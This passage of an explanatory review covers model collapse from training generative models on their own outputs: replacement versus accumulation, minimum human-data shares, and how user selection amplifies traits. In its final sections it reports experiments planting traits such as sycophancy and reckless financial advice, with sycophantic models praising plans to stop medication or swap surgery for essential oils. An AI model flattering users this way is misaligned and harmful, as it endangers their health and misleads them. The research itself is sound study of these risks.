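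Every model made one pass through its training set, so later models under accumulation trained for longer, and their slight improvement doesn't show that generated stories are as good as the originals. In a version with a fifth of the data, the first model's cross-entropy was 2.56 after one pass through the original stories and 1.99 after three. The fourth model under accumulation, which passed once through the original stories and three generated batches, reached 2.28. Rereading the original stories lowered cross-entropy more than adding generated ones, even with less training.

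The molecule experiment trained GeoDiff, a diffusion model that generates three-dimensional shapes for drug molecules, on 40,000 shapes. Over eight rounds, test loss stayed roughly constant under accumulation but rose under replacement, with nearly all of the increase coming in the first round of training on generated shapes.

For images, they trained variational autoencoders, which compress each picture into a short code and learn to reconstruct it, on 200,000 photographs of celebrities. Under replacement, the models eventually produced a single face. Under accumulation, test error rose much more slowly but kept rising. The faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared. The model could still reconstruct glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them. The researchers suggest that such details had shrunk to a small region of the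 code space, which random sampling seldom reaches.

This loss would not be expected from the counting example in the previous section. Under accumulation, any item in the human data stays in the training set, so the proportion of runs missing the one-in-1,000 item remains 37% after ten draws, compared with 84% under replacement. The celebrity photographs with glasses also stayed in the training set, yet the model stopped generating glasses. Keeping rare examples lets a model learn from them but does not guarantee that it will produce them at the right rate.

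### Accumulation on a fixed budget

Gerstgrasser and colleagues had not tested the settings in which Shumailov and colleagues found collapse. A largely overlapping team, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), tested them in *Collapse or Thrive*, comparing replacement and accumulation for Gaussians, kernel density estimates and language model fine-tuning.

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with $n$ samples per round, Kazdan and colleagues derive the average variance that remains after infinitely many rounds of accumulation:

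$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2]\to\sigma_0^2\,\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

When data accumulate, 98.4% of the variance remains permanently with 100 samples per round, whereas under replacement a typical run loses half in about 69 rounds. The mean ends about 0.13 standard deviations from the original, compared with 0.10 after the first fit. With 10 samples per round, 84% of the variance remains. For large $n$, the mean's expected squared displacement is $\pi^2/6$ times that of the first round, the same factor as in the regression.

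A kernel density estimate places a small bump on every data point and uses the sum of the bumps as the model. On four toy datasets, the loss on held-out data rose under replacement and stayed fairly stable under accumulation. Accumulation sometimes lowered the loss, because the generated points filled gaps between the original ones. However, the simplest version of the method can still have a loss that grows without limit under accumulation, though very slowly. Kazdan and colleagues avoid this by choosing the width of the bumps more carefully.

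Accumulation offers weaker protection here because each generated point is a data point plus a random offset, so every round adds blur that never cancels. The regression proof that accumulation bounds the error relies on errors that are random and partly cancel. If every model instead shifts its output by the same amount $b$ in the same direction, the tenth model is off by $10b$ under replacement and $2.9b$ under accumulation. Accumulation therefore only slows the shift, which keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

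The language experiment used Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a set of instructions with answers. At all three sizes, loss on human data rose over ten rounds when newly generated data replaced the earlier data, and remained stable when it was added to the earlier data.

Full accumulation is difficult in practice because training takes more compute every round. Kazdan and colleagues therefore added a third regime, in which all data stay in a pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Vu and colleagues consider this regime the most realistic. The human share of each sample shrinks as the pool grows. If the pool grows by 1,000 examples per round and each model trains on 1,000, the hundredth training set contains about ten human examples.

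They tested this regime in the same three settings, and also in linear regression and pretraining on TinyStories. In all five, the loss was higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement. It usually leveled off, but nobody had proved that it must. In estimating only the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, a rough calculation gives a plateau at about three times the first model's error, compared with 1.64 times when each model uses the whole pool. The pool's average settles even though the human share tends to zero, because each new batch is a smaller part of the pool than the last.

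That reasoning fails, and keeping human data is not enough, if the output of generative models grows too fast. If the pool doubles every round, the newest batch is always half of it, and the error in the same example grows each round by about a quarter of the first model's error, without levelling off. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mention an earlier image study by Martínez and colleagues in which accumulation seemed to end in collapse, but only when each round added twice as much generated data as the pool already held.

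Kazdan and colleagues also tested whether the number of human examples matters more than their share. They fine-tuned the smallest Gemma model on many mixtures of human and generated answers. Considered separately, the number of human examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss and their share explained 34%. Adding around 1,024 generated examples improved the model when there were 1,024 human examples or fewer. When there were more, adding generated examples almost always made the model worse, and an all-human set could beat a mixed one containing ten times as many human examples. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples is very different from pretraining, but the result shows that adding generated data can harm a model even without collapse.

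### How little human data can prevent collapse

If a developer keeps a fixed proportion of human data in every round, the guarantees are stronger. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, prove that retraining is stable under two conditions: the first model must be close enough to the human distribution, and the share of human data must be high enough. In that case, a small deviation from the best attainable model shrinks every round. In their notation, the condition on the data is

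$$\lambda\Big(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)<\frac12$$

where $\lambda$ is the ratio of generated to human data and $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the human distribution and the best model of the chosen type. The constants $L$ and $\alpha$ describe the shape of the training objective near its optimum. Even for a model type that can represent the human distribution perfectly, with $\varepsilon=0$, the theorem applies only if less than a third of the training set is generated.

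This condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues could not show that it is necessary. It clearly isn't when the model is just an average, because mixing in the human data multiplies any earlier deviation by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is below 1 for every finite $\lambda$. In their experiments, a diffusion model trained on small color photographs remained stable with as many generated images as real ones. On faces, it was stable with fewer than half as many generated images as real ones, but with equal numbers its quality could decline without leveling off. Retraining on generated images alone failed in every case.

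Bertrand and colleagues reused the same human images every round, so they conclude that fresh human data may be unnecessary, contrary to the experiments of Alemohammad and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the proof requires each model to start from its predecessor's weights, and they know of no leading model that was pretrained this way. The result better describes repeated fine-tuning. Fu et al. (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, analyze transformers that learn from examples in their input and also find that a constant proportion of human data ensures convergence.

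The most surprising result needs only one outside data point per round. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, study exponential families, a broad class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson. Each new model trains on $M$ samples from its predecessor and $m$ from an outside source $q$, such as people. With $m=0$ and ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting, the process collapses. With outside samples, the parameters $\theta$ of the successive models can instead settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation, with probability density

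$$p(\theta)\propto e^{-2m\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)}$$

provided that this expression has a finite total. $M$ does not appear in it, so a single human sample can prevent collapse among any number of generated ones. One would expect its influence to vanish as $M$ grows. It does shrink in proportion to $1/M$, but the variance of the random error that each round adds shrinks at the same rate, and the two remain in balance. Jangjoo and colleagues confirmed the formula in simulations of a small system of ten two-way switches over ten million rounds.

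Preventing collapse in this sense does not guarantee an accurate model. For a Gaussian with known variance, the formula implies that the model's mean keeps fluctuating around the human mean, with a typical deviation of $\sqrt{1/(2m)}$ standard deviations. With one human sample per round ($m = 1$), the typical deviation is 0.71 standard deviations, so the model would usually be badly off. With 50 human samples it is 0.1, whether there are a thousand generated samples or a billion. Long-run accuracy depends on the number of human samples in each round, not on their share of the data.

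A prior, which is an assumption built into the fitting procedure about which parameter values are plausible, can also prevent collapse. Many common forms of regularization, which penalize extreme parameter values, are equivalent to a prior. Without outside data, however, the long-run distribution of parameters depends only on the prior, so the model keeps some variety but eventually loses everything it learned from people. Priors do not always prevent collapse. With a Poisson distribution and an exponential prior, the average still falls to zero, whereas one outside data point per round prevents this. Jangjoo and colleagues caution that their theory assumes classical statistical conditions, while large neural networks have so many parameters that they work under very different conditions.

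These analyses follow a single chain of models, but models on the web train on one another's outputs. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) treats them as a network through which data flow. A model can train entirely on generated data without collapsing if the data come from a model that learns only from stable sources. It collapses if it receives data, even indirectly, from models cut off from all stable sources. In a setting that keeps the original human data, Vu and colleagues find that models learned from each other's private data through the generated text. This could improve the models, but they also became more alike on tasks they shared.

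### Eight definitions of collapse

Part of the disagreement with the first view is about words. The eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues found in their 28 papers are:

1. a catastrophic rise in the average loss on human data;
2. any rise in that loss compared with training on human data alone;
3. a loss that grows without limit over successive rounds;
4. variance shrinking toward zero;
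5. a change in the scaling law, the relation between the amount of training data and the loss;
6. the disappearance or blending of whole clusters of human data;
7. the disappearance of the tail;
8. the appearance of content with no basis in human data.

The same result can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. Alemohammad and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on accumulated data, and FID doubled by the fifth round and then leveled off. They called this collapse, in effect because FID had risen at all. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse, since FID did not grow without limit.

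Definitions can also shift within a paper, and Schaeffer and colleagues give the work of Shumailov and colleagues as an example. They argue that neither early nor late collapse accounts for its theorem on growing distance in the Gaussian model, where the mean's random walk drives the growth. In the OPT-125m experiment, average perplexity rose, fell somewhat and then leveled off. Schaeffer and colleagues would count this as collapse only because the later models began to produce text that the first model would almost never have produced.

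Schaeffer and colleagues then weigh the published studies by how closely they match the pretraining of leading models. They list five conditions: computing power grows, datasets grow, data quality improves, generated data are added to human data instead of replacing them, and the human share of the data declines. Most predictions of catastrophe come from studies in which generated data replace human data. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore do not expect average loss to rise catastrophically or without limit.

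Their argument about timescales is less convincing. In the counting model of Shumailov and colleagues, the expected number of rounds until only one outcome remains is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original data. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing that kind of collapse. But as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, this is only the most extreme form of collapse. In the counting example, most of the rarest items disappear long before overall variety halves.

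Their preferred measure, expected loss, is also open to dispute. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* argues that it gives developers little guidance, because it averages over many hypothetical chains of models and a developer trains only one. The paper proposes defining collapse by the probability that a single chain ends up at least some fixed distance from the truth. Under replacement the two measures can differ greatly, as they do for the variance in the Gaussian model. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still found no general definition of collapse.

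The two views are closer on rare content than the dispute suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues predict that models will lose parts of the tail and some whole clusters of human data even under realistic conditions, though they can't say how many or how quickly. They consider this a real harm, which often falls on minority groups, and want researchers to focus more on it and less on predictions that models will become useless. They also knew of no work that connected such losses to the choice between replacement and accumulation. Kazdan and colleagues' Gaussian theorem makes that connection for variance, but the other guarantees for accumulation mostly concern average loss, which can stay low even when a dialect disappears from the model's output.

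## The view that selection pushes content toward extremes

People choose which generated data to publish, whereas the first two views mostly treat that data as a random sample of what a model produces. Ferbach and colleagues argue that these choices determine the outcome of repeated training. Their main theorems assume unlimited samples and a model that reproduces its training data exactly, which rules out all the errors behind the first view. Under these assumptions, content changes only through selection. The change can happen within a few rounds, and larger samples don't slow it.

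### Keeping one output out of several

In each round, a user sees $K$ outputs drawn independently from the current model and keeps one. The chance of keeping a given output is proportional to the exponential of its reward $r$:

$$P(\text{keep }x_k)=\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

For two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model from RLHF. The next model trains only on the outputs users kept. This training doesn't require the rewards or the rejected outputs, so developers who collect what people publish can optimize for those people's preferences without meaning to.

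Selection multiplies the probability of each output by a factor that depends on its competition:

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,H_t(x),\qquad H_t(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{K\,e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}e^{r(x_j)}}\right]$$

The expectation is over the $K-1$ competing outputs. The factor is below $K$, so in each round an output can at most double its share when users choose between two outputs, or quadruple it when they choose among four, as on Midjourney.

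When $K$ is large, the sum in the denominator is close to $K$ times the average of $e^r$, and the formula becomes much simpler:

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]}\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_t(x)\propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$$

The best attainable model in RLHF is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The two expressions match when $\beta=1/t$, so $t$ rounds of selection have the same effect as one RLHF run with a penalty weight of $1/t$. Two rounds correspond to $\beta=0.5$, which in the first section's example raised the share of answers opening with a compliment from 20% to 65%. A developer using RLHF chooses the penalty weight, but in the loop the equivalent weight falls every round without anyone choosing it.

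### Why the reward rises and its variance vanishes

Selection has no effect if all outputs score the same. The more their scores differ, the more there is to gain from choosing among them. For large $K$, the average of $e^r$ in the next round is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{2r}]}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^r]}=\mathbb{E}_t[e^r]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^r]}$$

The gain is the variance divided by the average. (Population geneticists know this relation as Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.) For any $K$, Ferbach and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form:

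$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^r]\ge\mathbb{E}_t[e^r]+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^r]}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward that the first model's outputs can reach, and the proof requires such a maximum to exist. The average can never exceed $e^{r_*}$, so the total gain is at most $e^{r_*}$ minus the starting average. Each gain is at least a fixed fraction of the variance, so the variances over all rounds have a finite sum and shrink to zero.

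The average cannot stall below the maximum, because the share of outputs close to the maximum never falls from one round to the next. While the average is clearly below the maximum, those outputs keep the variance above some minimum, so the average keeps rising.

Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions to one another, because selection depends only on the reward. If a model writes three sonnets for every limerick and both earn the highest reward, the ratio stays at three to one while outputs with lower rewards disappear.

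A small change in reward can break such ties. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) prove in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* that, without human or other reference data, the outcome is unstable under bounded changes in the reward. If users' reward for limericks rises by only 0.01, then after 1,000 large-$K$ rounds the odds of a limerick have grown by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, and only one poem in about 7,300 is a sonnet.

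### How a mild preference makes an extreme output typical

Suppose the strength $x$ of some trait, such as enthusiasm in restaurant reviews, starts as a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is $0.3x$. Given two reviews one standard deviation apart, users then choose the more enthusiastic one 57% of the time, which is a weak preference. Multiplying the normal density by $e^{0.3x}$ moves its mean by 0.3 and leaves its variance alone:

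$$e^{-x^2/2}\,e^{0.3\,t\,x}\;\propto\;e^{-(x-0.3t)^2/2}$$

After ten large-$K$ rounds, the mean is 3, a level that only about one in 740 of the first model's reviews reached. Reviews at or below the original average have fallen from half of the total to one in 740. A single RLHF run with $\beta=0.1$ would have the same result, by the equivalence above.

When users choose between only two reviews, the mean shifts more slowly, by about 0.14 in the first round instead of 0.3.

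Selection can also move traits that nobody rewards. If exclamation mark use and enthusiasm are jointly normal in the first model, with a correlation of 0.5, then after ten large-$K$ rounds the mean use of exclamation marks is 1.5 standard deviations above its starting value.

The variance of the trait stays at 1 throughout. This is consistent with the theorem, which does not apply here because the reward has no maximum. The mean keeps moving by 0.3 per round, but a developer who monitored only the variety of the reviews would not notice this shift.

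With a bounded reward, variety does shrink. Suppose the reward stops rising once enthusiasm reaches 3, so that it equals $0.3\min(x,3)$. By round 20, half of all reviews are at or above 3 and the standard deviation has fallen to 0.39. In the limit, every review is above 3 and gets the same reward. Enthusiasm then has the same distribution as in the most enthusiastic 1 in 740 of the first model's reviews, with a mean of 3.28 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

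Both versions assume that users never find a review too enthusiastic. If the reward instead peaked at a strength of 1, repeated selection would bring the mean to 1 and narrow the spread around it. Reviews would become uniform and only modestly exaggerated. Selection therefore produces extremes only where the review users like most is extreme, or where their liking has no peak within the range the model can produce.

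### How much human data holds a popular feature back

Many traits are simply present or absent. Suppose 10% of outputs end with a question, and that when a user compares one that does with one that doesn't, the question wins 60% of the time. Pairs of the same kind leave the share unchanged, so if $f$ is the current share, the next one is

$$f_{t+1}=f_t^2+2(0.6)f_t(1-f_t)=f_t+0.2\,f_t(1-f_t)$$

The term $f(1-f)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no feature, so growth again depends on variance. The share rises to 11.8% in the first round, passes 50% in round 12 and reaches 90% in round 22.

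Now let a fraction $h$ of each training set consist of the original human data, in which 10% of texts end with a question:

$$f_{t+1}=0.1h+(1-h)\,[f_t+0.2\,f_t(1-f_t)]$$

When half the data is human, the share settles near 12%. The table gives the final share for other mixtures and for a feature that wins 90% of mixed pairs.

| Human share of each training set | Feature wins 60% of mixed pairs | Feature wins 90% of mixed pairs |
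|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 55% | 88% |
| 20% | 25% | 73% |
| 50% | 12% | 25% |

Under the weaker preference, a rare feature wins 60% of mixed pairs and becomes 20% more common each round. Replacing about one sixth of the data with human text cancels that growth. For a feature that wins 90% of mixed pairs, the human share needed is 44%.

Accumulation, the second view's remedy, also helps, but much more against weak preferences than against strong ones. If developers add each round's selected outputs to all earlier data, in batches of equal size, the weakly preferred feature reaches only about 15% after 12 rounds. Its share never stops growing, but it would take tens of thousands of rounds to reach half. A feature that wins 90% of mixed pairs would reach half in fewer than 30 rounds.

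Ferbach and colleagues studied training on a mixture of human and generated data, with and without selection. Without selection, they showed that the loop is stable around the human distribution for any fixed mix of the two, provided the best attainable model is close enough to that distribution. Bertrand and colleagues had required human data to make up more than two thirds of the training set. With selection, the loop no longer stays at the human distribution. The average of $e^r$ remains above its level in the human data, by an amount that depends on its variance there.

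They also limit how far the model can move. Let $\lambda$ be the ratio of generated to human data. If $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, no output ever becomes more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda(K-1)}$$

times as common as in the human data. When users choose between two outputs and a third of the data is generated, an output can at most double its original share. The example with half human data lies exactly at the edge of this condition, where the bound becomes infinite, yet the feature gained only two percentage points. The bound is evidently a cautious one. When users choose among four images, it applies only if more than three quarters of the training set is human.

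Zhao and colleagues reach the same threshold by a different argument. Above it, the loop approaches the same outcome from any starting point. A small change in the reward changes that outcome only slightly, so a slight preference for limericks would not eliminate sonnets.

### Classifiers in place of users

To illustrate the theory, Ferbach and colleagues trained an image model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and the selection rule kept 2,500 of them for retraining. The rewards came not from people but from a classifier that recognized the ten classes with 92% accuracy.

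In the first test, an image's reward was five times the classifier's estimated probability that it showed an airplane. Over ten rounds of retraining, airplanes came to dominate the output and the average reward rose steadily, as the theorem predicts.

In the second, more revealing test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its best guess, whatever the class. The reward did not explicitly favor any class, such as airplanes or frogs, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix of classes became more and more uneven. As with the correlated exclamation mark in the earlier example, selecting for clear images also selected for the classes that tend to look clear.

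These runs had mixed results on standard quality measures. FID rose sharply, which Ferbach and colleagues attribute mostly to the uneven classes. Precision improved, as it had when Alemohammad and colleagues favored typical images.

When human photographs made up two thirds of each training set, selection for confidence left the classes roughly even. The average reward still increased at first and then leveled off. Running such loops takes a lot of computation, so most of the published graphs show a single run, but three repetitions of the test of selection for confidence gave very similar curves.

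### When preferences shift with exposure

All of this assumes that users' tastes stay the same while the content around them changes. In work from October 2026, Wei and colleagues drop that assumption. They describe each output by a vector of features $\varphi(x)$ and users' tastes by a vector $w$. The reward is the dot product of the two, so it is highest when an output points in the direction that users prefer. After each round, tastes move a fraction $\beta$ of the way toward the average features of the new model's output:

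$$r_t(x)=w_t\cdot\varphi(x),\qquad w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[\varphi(x)]$$

A further parameter $\tau$ determines how sharply users choose. The weight of an output in the selection is $e^{\tau r}$.

Without human data, any output can become the permanent winner. If the model produces only airplanes and users' tastes have fully adapted to airplanes, neither will change again, and the same is true of cats or frogs. The highest-scoring output in the first model always wins if tastes are fixed, but when tastes shift, the winner depends on where the model and its users start. Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in.

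The proof is narrower than its name suggests, because it applies only to an output that already dominates and closely matches users' tastes. With the CIFAR-10 classes as the paper describes them, a class would have to start with more than 87.5% of the output for the proof to apply. Whether a class can come to dominate from a 10% share has to be judged from the experiments.

In those experiments, an image model generated 10,000 images per round and the selection rule kept half of them, with $\tau=5$ and $\beta=0.01$. When tastes initially favored airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10% of the output to over 95% in 20 rounds, and when tastes initially favored cats, cats came to dominate instead. When GPT-2 was trained on a selection of its own news texts and sports was the initial favorite, over 90% of its output was sports news by the tenth round.

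These results show lock-in, but they provide little evidence about the effect of shifting tastes. With $\beta=0.01$, at least 82% of the original taste vector remains after 20 rounds, and a completely fixed preference for airplanes would also have led to airplanes. When Wei and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.3, airplanes took over more slowly, so in this setup adapting to the model's output initially protected variety. Tastes first moved toward the still varied output, which made users less choosy, and the preference for airplanes recovered only as airplanes became more common.

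Wei and colleagues assume, in every version they spell out, that users' tastes move toward the model's output. In support, they cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant moved people's own opinions toward the assistant's. But a shift in opinions does not establish that people come to prefer a model's style. Repetition can also make a style tiresome, and if users grew tired of whatever became common, selection would start to favor something else.

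### Human data as a floor

Wei and colleagues prove that if every round includes enough human data to keep the share of generated data below a certain level, the model and its users always settle into the same state, regardless of where they started. When an even mix of real photographs made up 90% of each training set, the ten classes ended up with close to equal shares whether the initial preference was for airplanes or for cats.

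The theorem does not cover that experiment. Its condition depends on worst-case constants that grow extremely fast with $\tau$, and at $\tau=5$ it holds only if fewer than about one image in ten billion is generated. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that larger shares of generated images work in practice.

When half of the training images were generated, airplanes stabilized at around 50% of the output. A simple calculation predicts about 55%, because selection this strong fills almost all of the generated half with airplanes, and airplanes also make up a tenth of the photographs in the other half. The human data guaranteed the other nine classes a minimum share but did not weaken the preference itself. When a feature was preferred in only 60% of mixed pairs, the same proportion of human data kept it at 12%.

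If human data limit how far a class can shrink, developers can choose which classes to protect. Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to stay above 8% of the output, and assigned these classes a high collection cost. When photographs spread evenly across all classes made up half of each training set, the four classes missed the target, ending between 5.9% and 7.7%. Raising the share of photographs to 80% met the target but cost 1.6 times as much. Their algorithm found a mix that also met the target and cost only 7% more than the half-photograph mix. Photographs made up a third of the data, nearly all of them showing the four classes, which ended between 8.4% and 11.3%.

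The cheaper solution includes no photographs of birds, cats, deer or dogs, because nobody had asked to protect them. Like the forecasts of rare-mode loss in the first view, the method helps only with content that someone has thought to name.

### One reward for everyone

The basic theory also uses the same reward for all users. Zhao and colleagues add random variation to represent both disagreement between users and inconsistency within one user. In the large-$K$ case, an output's success then depends on its average value of $e^r$, which favors divisive content. If half of all users give an output a reward of 1 and the other half give it −1, its average $e^r$ is 1.54, compared with 1 for an output that everyone scores at 0. Both outputs have the same average reward, but after ten rounds the ratio of the divisive output to the other has grown about 76-fold.

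*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) proves that alternating between two conflicting rewards can also preserve variety, by keeping the outputs that score highest under each. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies models that train on one another's outputs, where even well-meant selection may move a model away from its own users' preferences.

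### Imperfect learning

Real models do not reproduce their training data exactly, which slows selection considerably. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Wei and colleagues, an airplane had about $e^5\approx148$ times the weight of any other image. With perfect fitting and unrestricted selection, airplanes would have gone from 10% to 94% of the output in one round. In each of three runs, a diffusion model took ten rounds to reach 58% or 59%. Part of the delay may come from the selection step, since keeping half of all candidates can at most double a class's share if no image is picked twice. Wei and colleagues attribute the delay to the training, because the diffusion model's images became blurrier each round, which made the classifier less confident that they showed airplanes.

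The GPT-2 results departed further from the theory. Even when the model trained only on real news with equal numbers of texts on four topics, it did not produce the topics equally often, and their shares of its output fluctuated from round to round. The favored topic still took over when the model trained only on generated texts that had been selected.

Imperfect fitting could also push a trait further than the theory allows. In the mathematical model, selection only reweights what the first model could already produce. If the enthusiasm of 10,000 reviews follows a standard normal distribution, the most enthusiastic one typically has a strength of just under 4. A model that could only copy its training examples would never go beyond that. A model that fitted a normal curve to the selected reviews would produce stronger ones in the next round, and could eventually reach strengths that no human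 reviewer had ever shown. The theory leaves out generalization, so it can't be used to determine which of these a large language model resembles.

### Whether selection reaches training

The argument also holds only if selected outputs make up a substantial part of later training data. Besides the Midjourney images in JourneyDB, Ferbach and colleagues give the example of LAION-Aesthetics. A reward model trained on people's ratings in the Simulacra Aesthetic Captions dataset selected the images for this collection, some of which were generated. The documentation for the ratings warns that the raters were not diverse and came mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. If this view is right, the tastes of this small group could influence models made by developers who never hired them.

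Both examples concern images, and neither shows how much of a typical training set is selected material. People also post generated content because it is funny, strange or wrong, and automated sites publish it without anyone selecting it. Unselected material dilutes the effect. If users had chosen only a tenth of the generated texts and the rest were a random sample, the feature that wins 60% of mixed pairs would take about 110 rounds to pass half, instead of 12. Developers pretrain new large models months apart, so 110 rounds would take decades. Selection affects training far more directly when a company records its users' choices and trains on them.

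## The view that models mostly inherit traits without amplifying them

A model that copies its training data exactly passes every trait on at its existing strength, so without selection nothing makes the trait grow. Imperfect copying tends to weaken it. Suppose every round starts from the same initial model, in which a trait has strength $x_0$, and training on the newest outputs closes a fraction $c$ of the distance to the previous model:

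$$x_{t+1}=x_0+c\,(x_t-x_0)$$

With $c=1$, the trait never changes. With $c=0.95$, only 36% of the original excess is left after 20 rounds. A trait can grow only if training makes the model show it more strongly than its training examples do. People who hold the fourth view think this rarely happens outside preference training, and their main evidence is the work of Roe and colleagues. The word "idempotent" in that paper's title is a mathematical term for an operation that has no further effect when repeated.

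### Planting and copying seven traits

In each experiment, they gave a model one trait by fine-tuning it on a small set of examples written by another model. The seven traits were superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone they call bliss, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's shares, and misalignment, which here meant reckless financial advice. In every later round of the SFT experiments, the latest model answered open-ended questions about personal dilemmas, and a fresh copy of the initial model trained on those answers. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the answers to 12 test questions per trait. A lasting gain of 15 points over the seed model again counted as amplification.

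Superstitious optimism met that definition when they planted it with 24 examples and drew 30 or 40 answers per round. With 26 examples, the score fell to nearly zero by the sixth cycle. More data per round made inheritance steadier but did not produce growth. With 250 or 1,000 answers per round, bliss stayed roughly constant, and in longer runs it persisted for 20 cycles. By the formula above, copying must have been almost complete in those runs.

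The document experiments imitated training on web text on a small scale. The models wrote freely from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", and fresh copies trained on those documents. Across three traits and four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. In the largest model, both bliss and misalignment grew with 30 documents per round but held steady or faded with 50. Five of the 12 cases involved the NVIDIA trait, for which the test questions and the judge measured general caution, not opinions about the company.

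The 15-point threshold can also miss growth, because a model that starts above 85 cannot gain 15 points. The planting procedure aimed for seed models at several levels, up to 80 points.

### Repeating the runs that grew

With only 30 or 40 samples per round, some chains should drift upward by chance, as rare items did in the counting example. To find out how much depended on luck, Roe and colleagues repeated the SFT runs in which a trait had grown, keeping the original seed model but changing the random seeds for everything after it. Amplification recurred in 43 of 170 runs, including 36 of the 60 for hopelessness but only 7 of the 110 for other traits. Chance in the later rounds can't explain such a high rate for hopelessness, so something about those seed models must have favored growth.

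When the seed model was also retrained, amplification recurred in only one of 170 runs. This figure overstates how fragile amplification is, because many of the retrained seed models never acquired the trait and so had nothing to amplify. They often failed to acquire it because a trait's strength depends steeply on the number of planting examples. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples moved the seed model from the 5-point level to the 40-point level, and two more took it past 80.

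### Preference training on the same weights

The DPO experiments, by contrast, amplified some traits. The preferred answer in each pair always came from the newest model and the rejected one from the initial model, to simulate users who consistently prefer the latest version. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, optimism and bliss grew strongly, misanthropy grew moderately and misalignment hardly grew at all. Optimism also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two rounds back. In the early rounds, the judge scored the models about the same as the initial one, so the growth began with a difference too small for the judge to detect.

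The traits mostly did not grow when every round restarted from the initial weights. Roe and colleagues explain that in continual training, where the weights carry over, each round pushes the model toward its predecessor and away from the initial model, and these pushes compound.

In theory, however, restarting should not be enough to prevent growth. If the preferred answers come from model $\pi_{j-1}$ and the rejected ones from the initial model $\pi_0$, the best solution to the DPO loss is

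$$\pi_j(y)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{j-1}(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model from which the round begins. Suppose 10% of the initial model's answers mention luck and 20% of the newest model's do, with no other difference between them. At $\beta=0.4$, the highest value in the experiments, the optimum is 65% for a round that continues from the newest model and 46% for one that restarts. Both are well above 20%.

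Training stopped far short of that optimum. Most runs made a single pass over 40 to 160 pairs per round at a low learning rate, and the restarted models barely acquired the trait, so they are a weak test of whether an established trait would grow. Roe and colleagues also tried stronger training. With a large dataset and a constant learning rate, scores rose but stopped rising after the second cycle. Much higher learning rates produced little growth and mostly incoherent text. The case for restarting is good but not conclusive, and it may depend on how thoroughly each round trains.

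Carrying the weights over is not enough to cause amplification either. Roe and colleagues found no significant amplification when one model trained continually on its own documents without preferences. Hopelessness was an exception in the SFT experiments, where it sometimes grew whether or not the weights carried over.

### Growth at the cost of coherence

In the SFT and document experiments, amplifying a trait usually ruined the text. The most superstitious model eventually answered almost entirely in emoji associated with luck, and the judge gave those answers close to the maximum score for superstition. Models with the hopelessness trait repeated apologies or echoed the question. Roe and colleagues argue that this damage makes amplification largely self-defeating. It also means their count of amplified runs includes some models that had stopped giving usable answers.

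Continual DPO caused less damage. Coherence scores stayed fairly high in most runs, but in the DPO run examined most closely, the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth cycle. The bliss model, for example, produced strings of brief reassurances.

Sycophancy is a more worrying exception, because the SFT models that became more sycophantic still wrote fluently. They praised plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils, and relied heavily on the template "You're not just X, you're Y". Incoherence therefore offers the least protection against sycophancy, which selection is likely to favor because users may well reward flattery.

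### Biases the model already had

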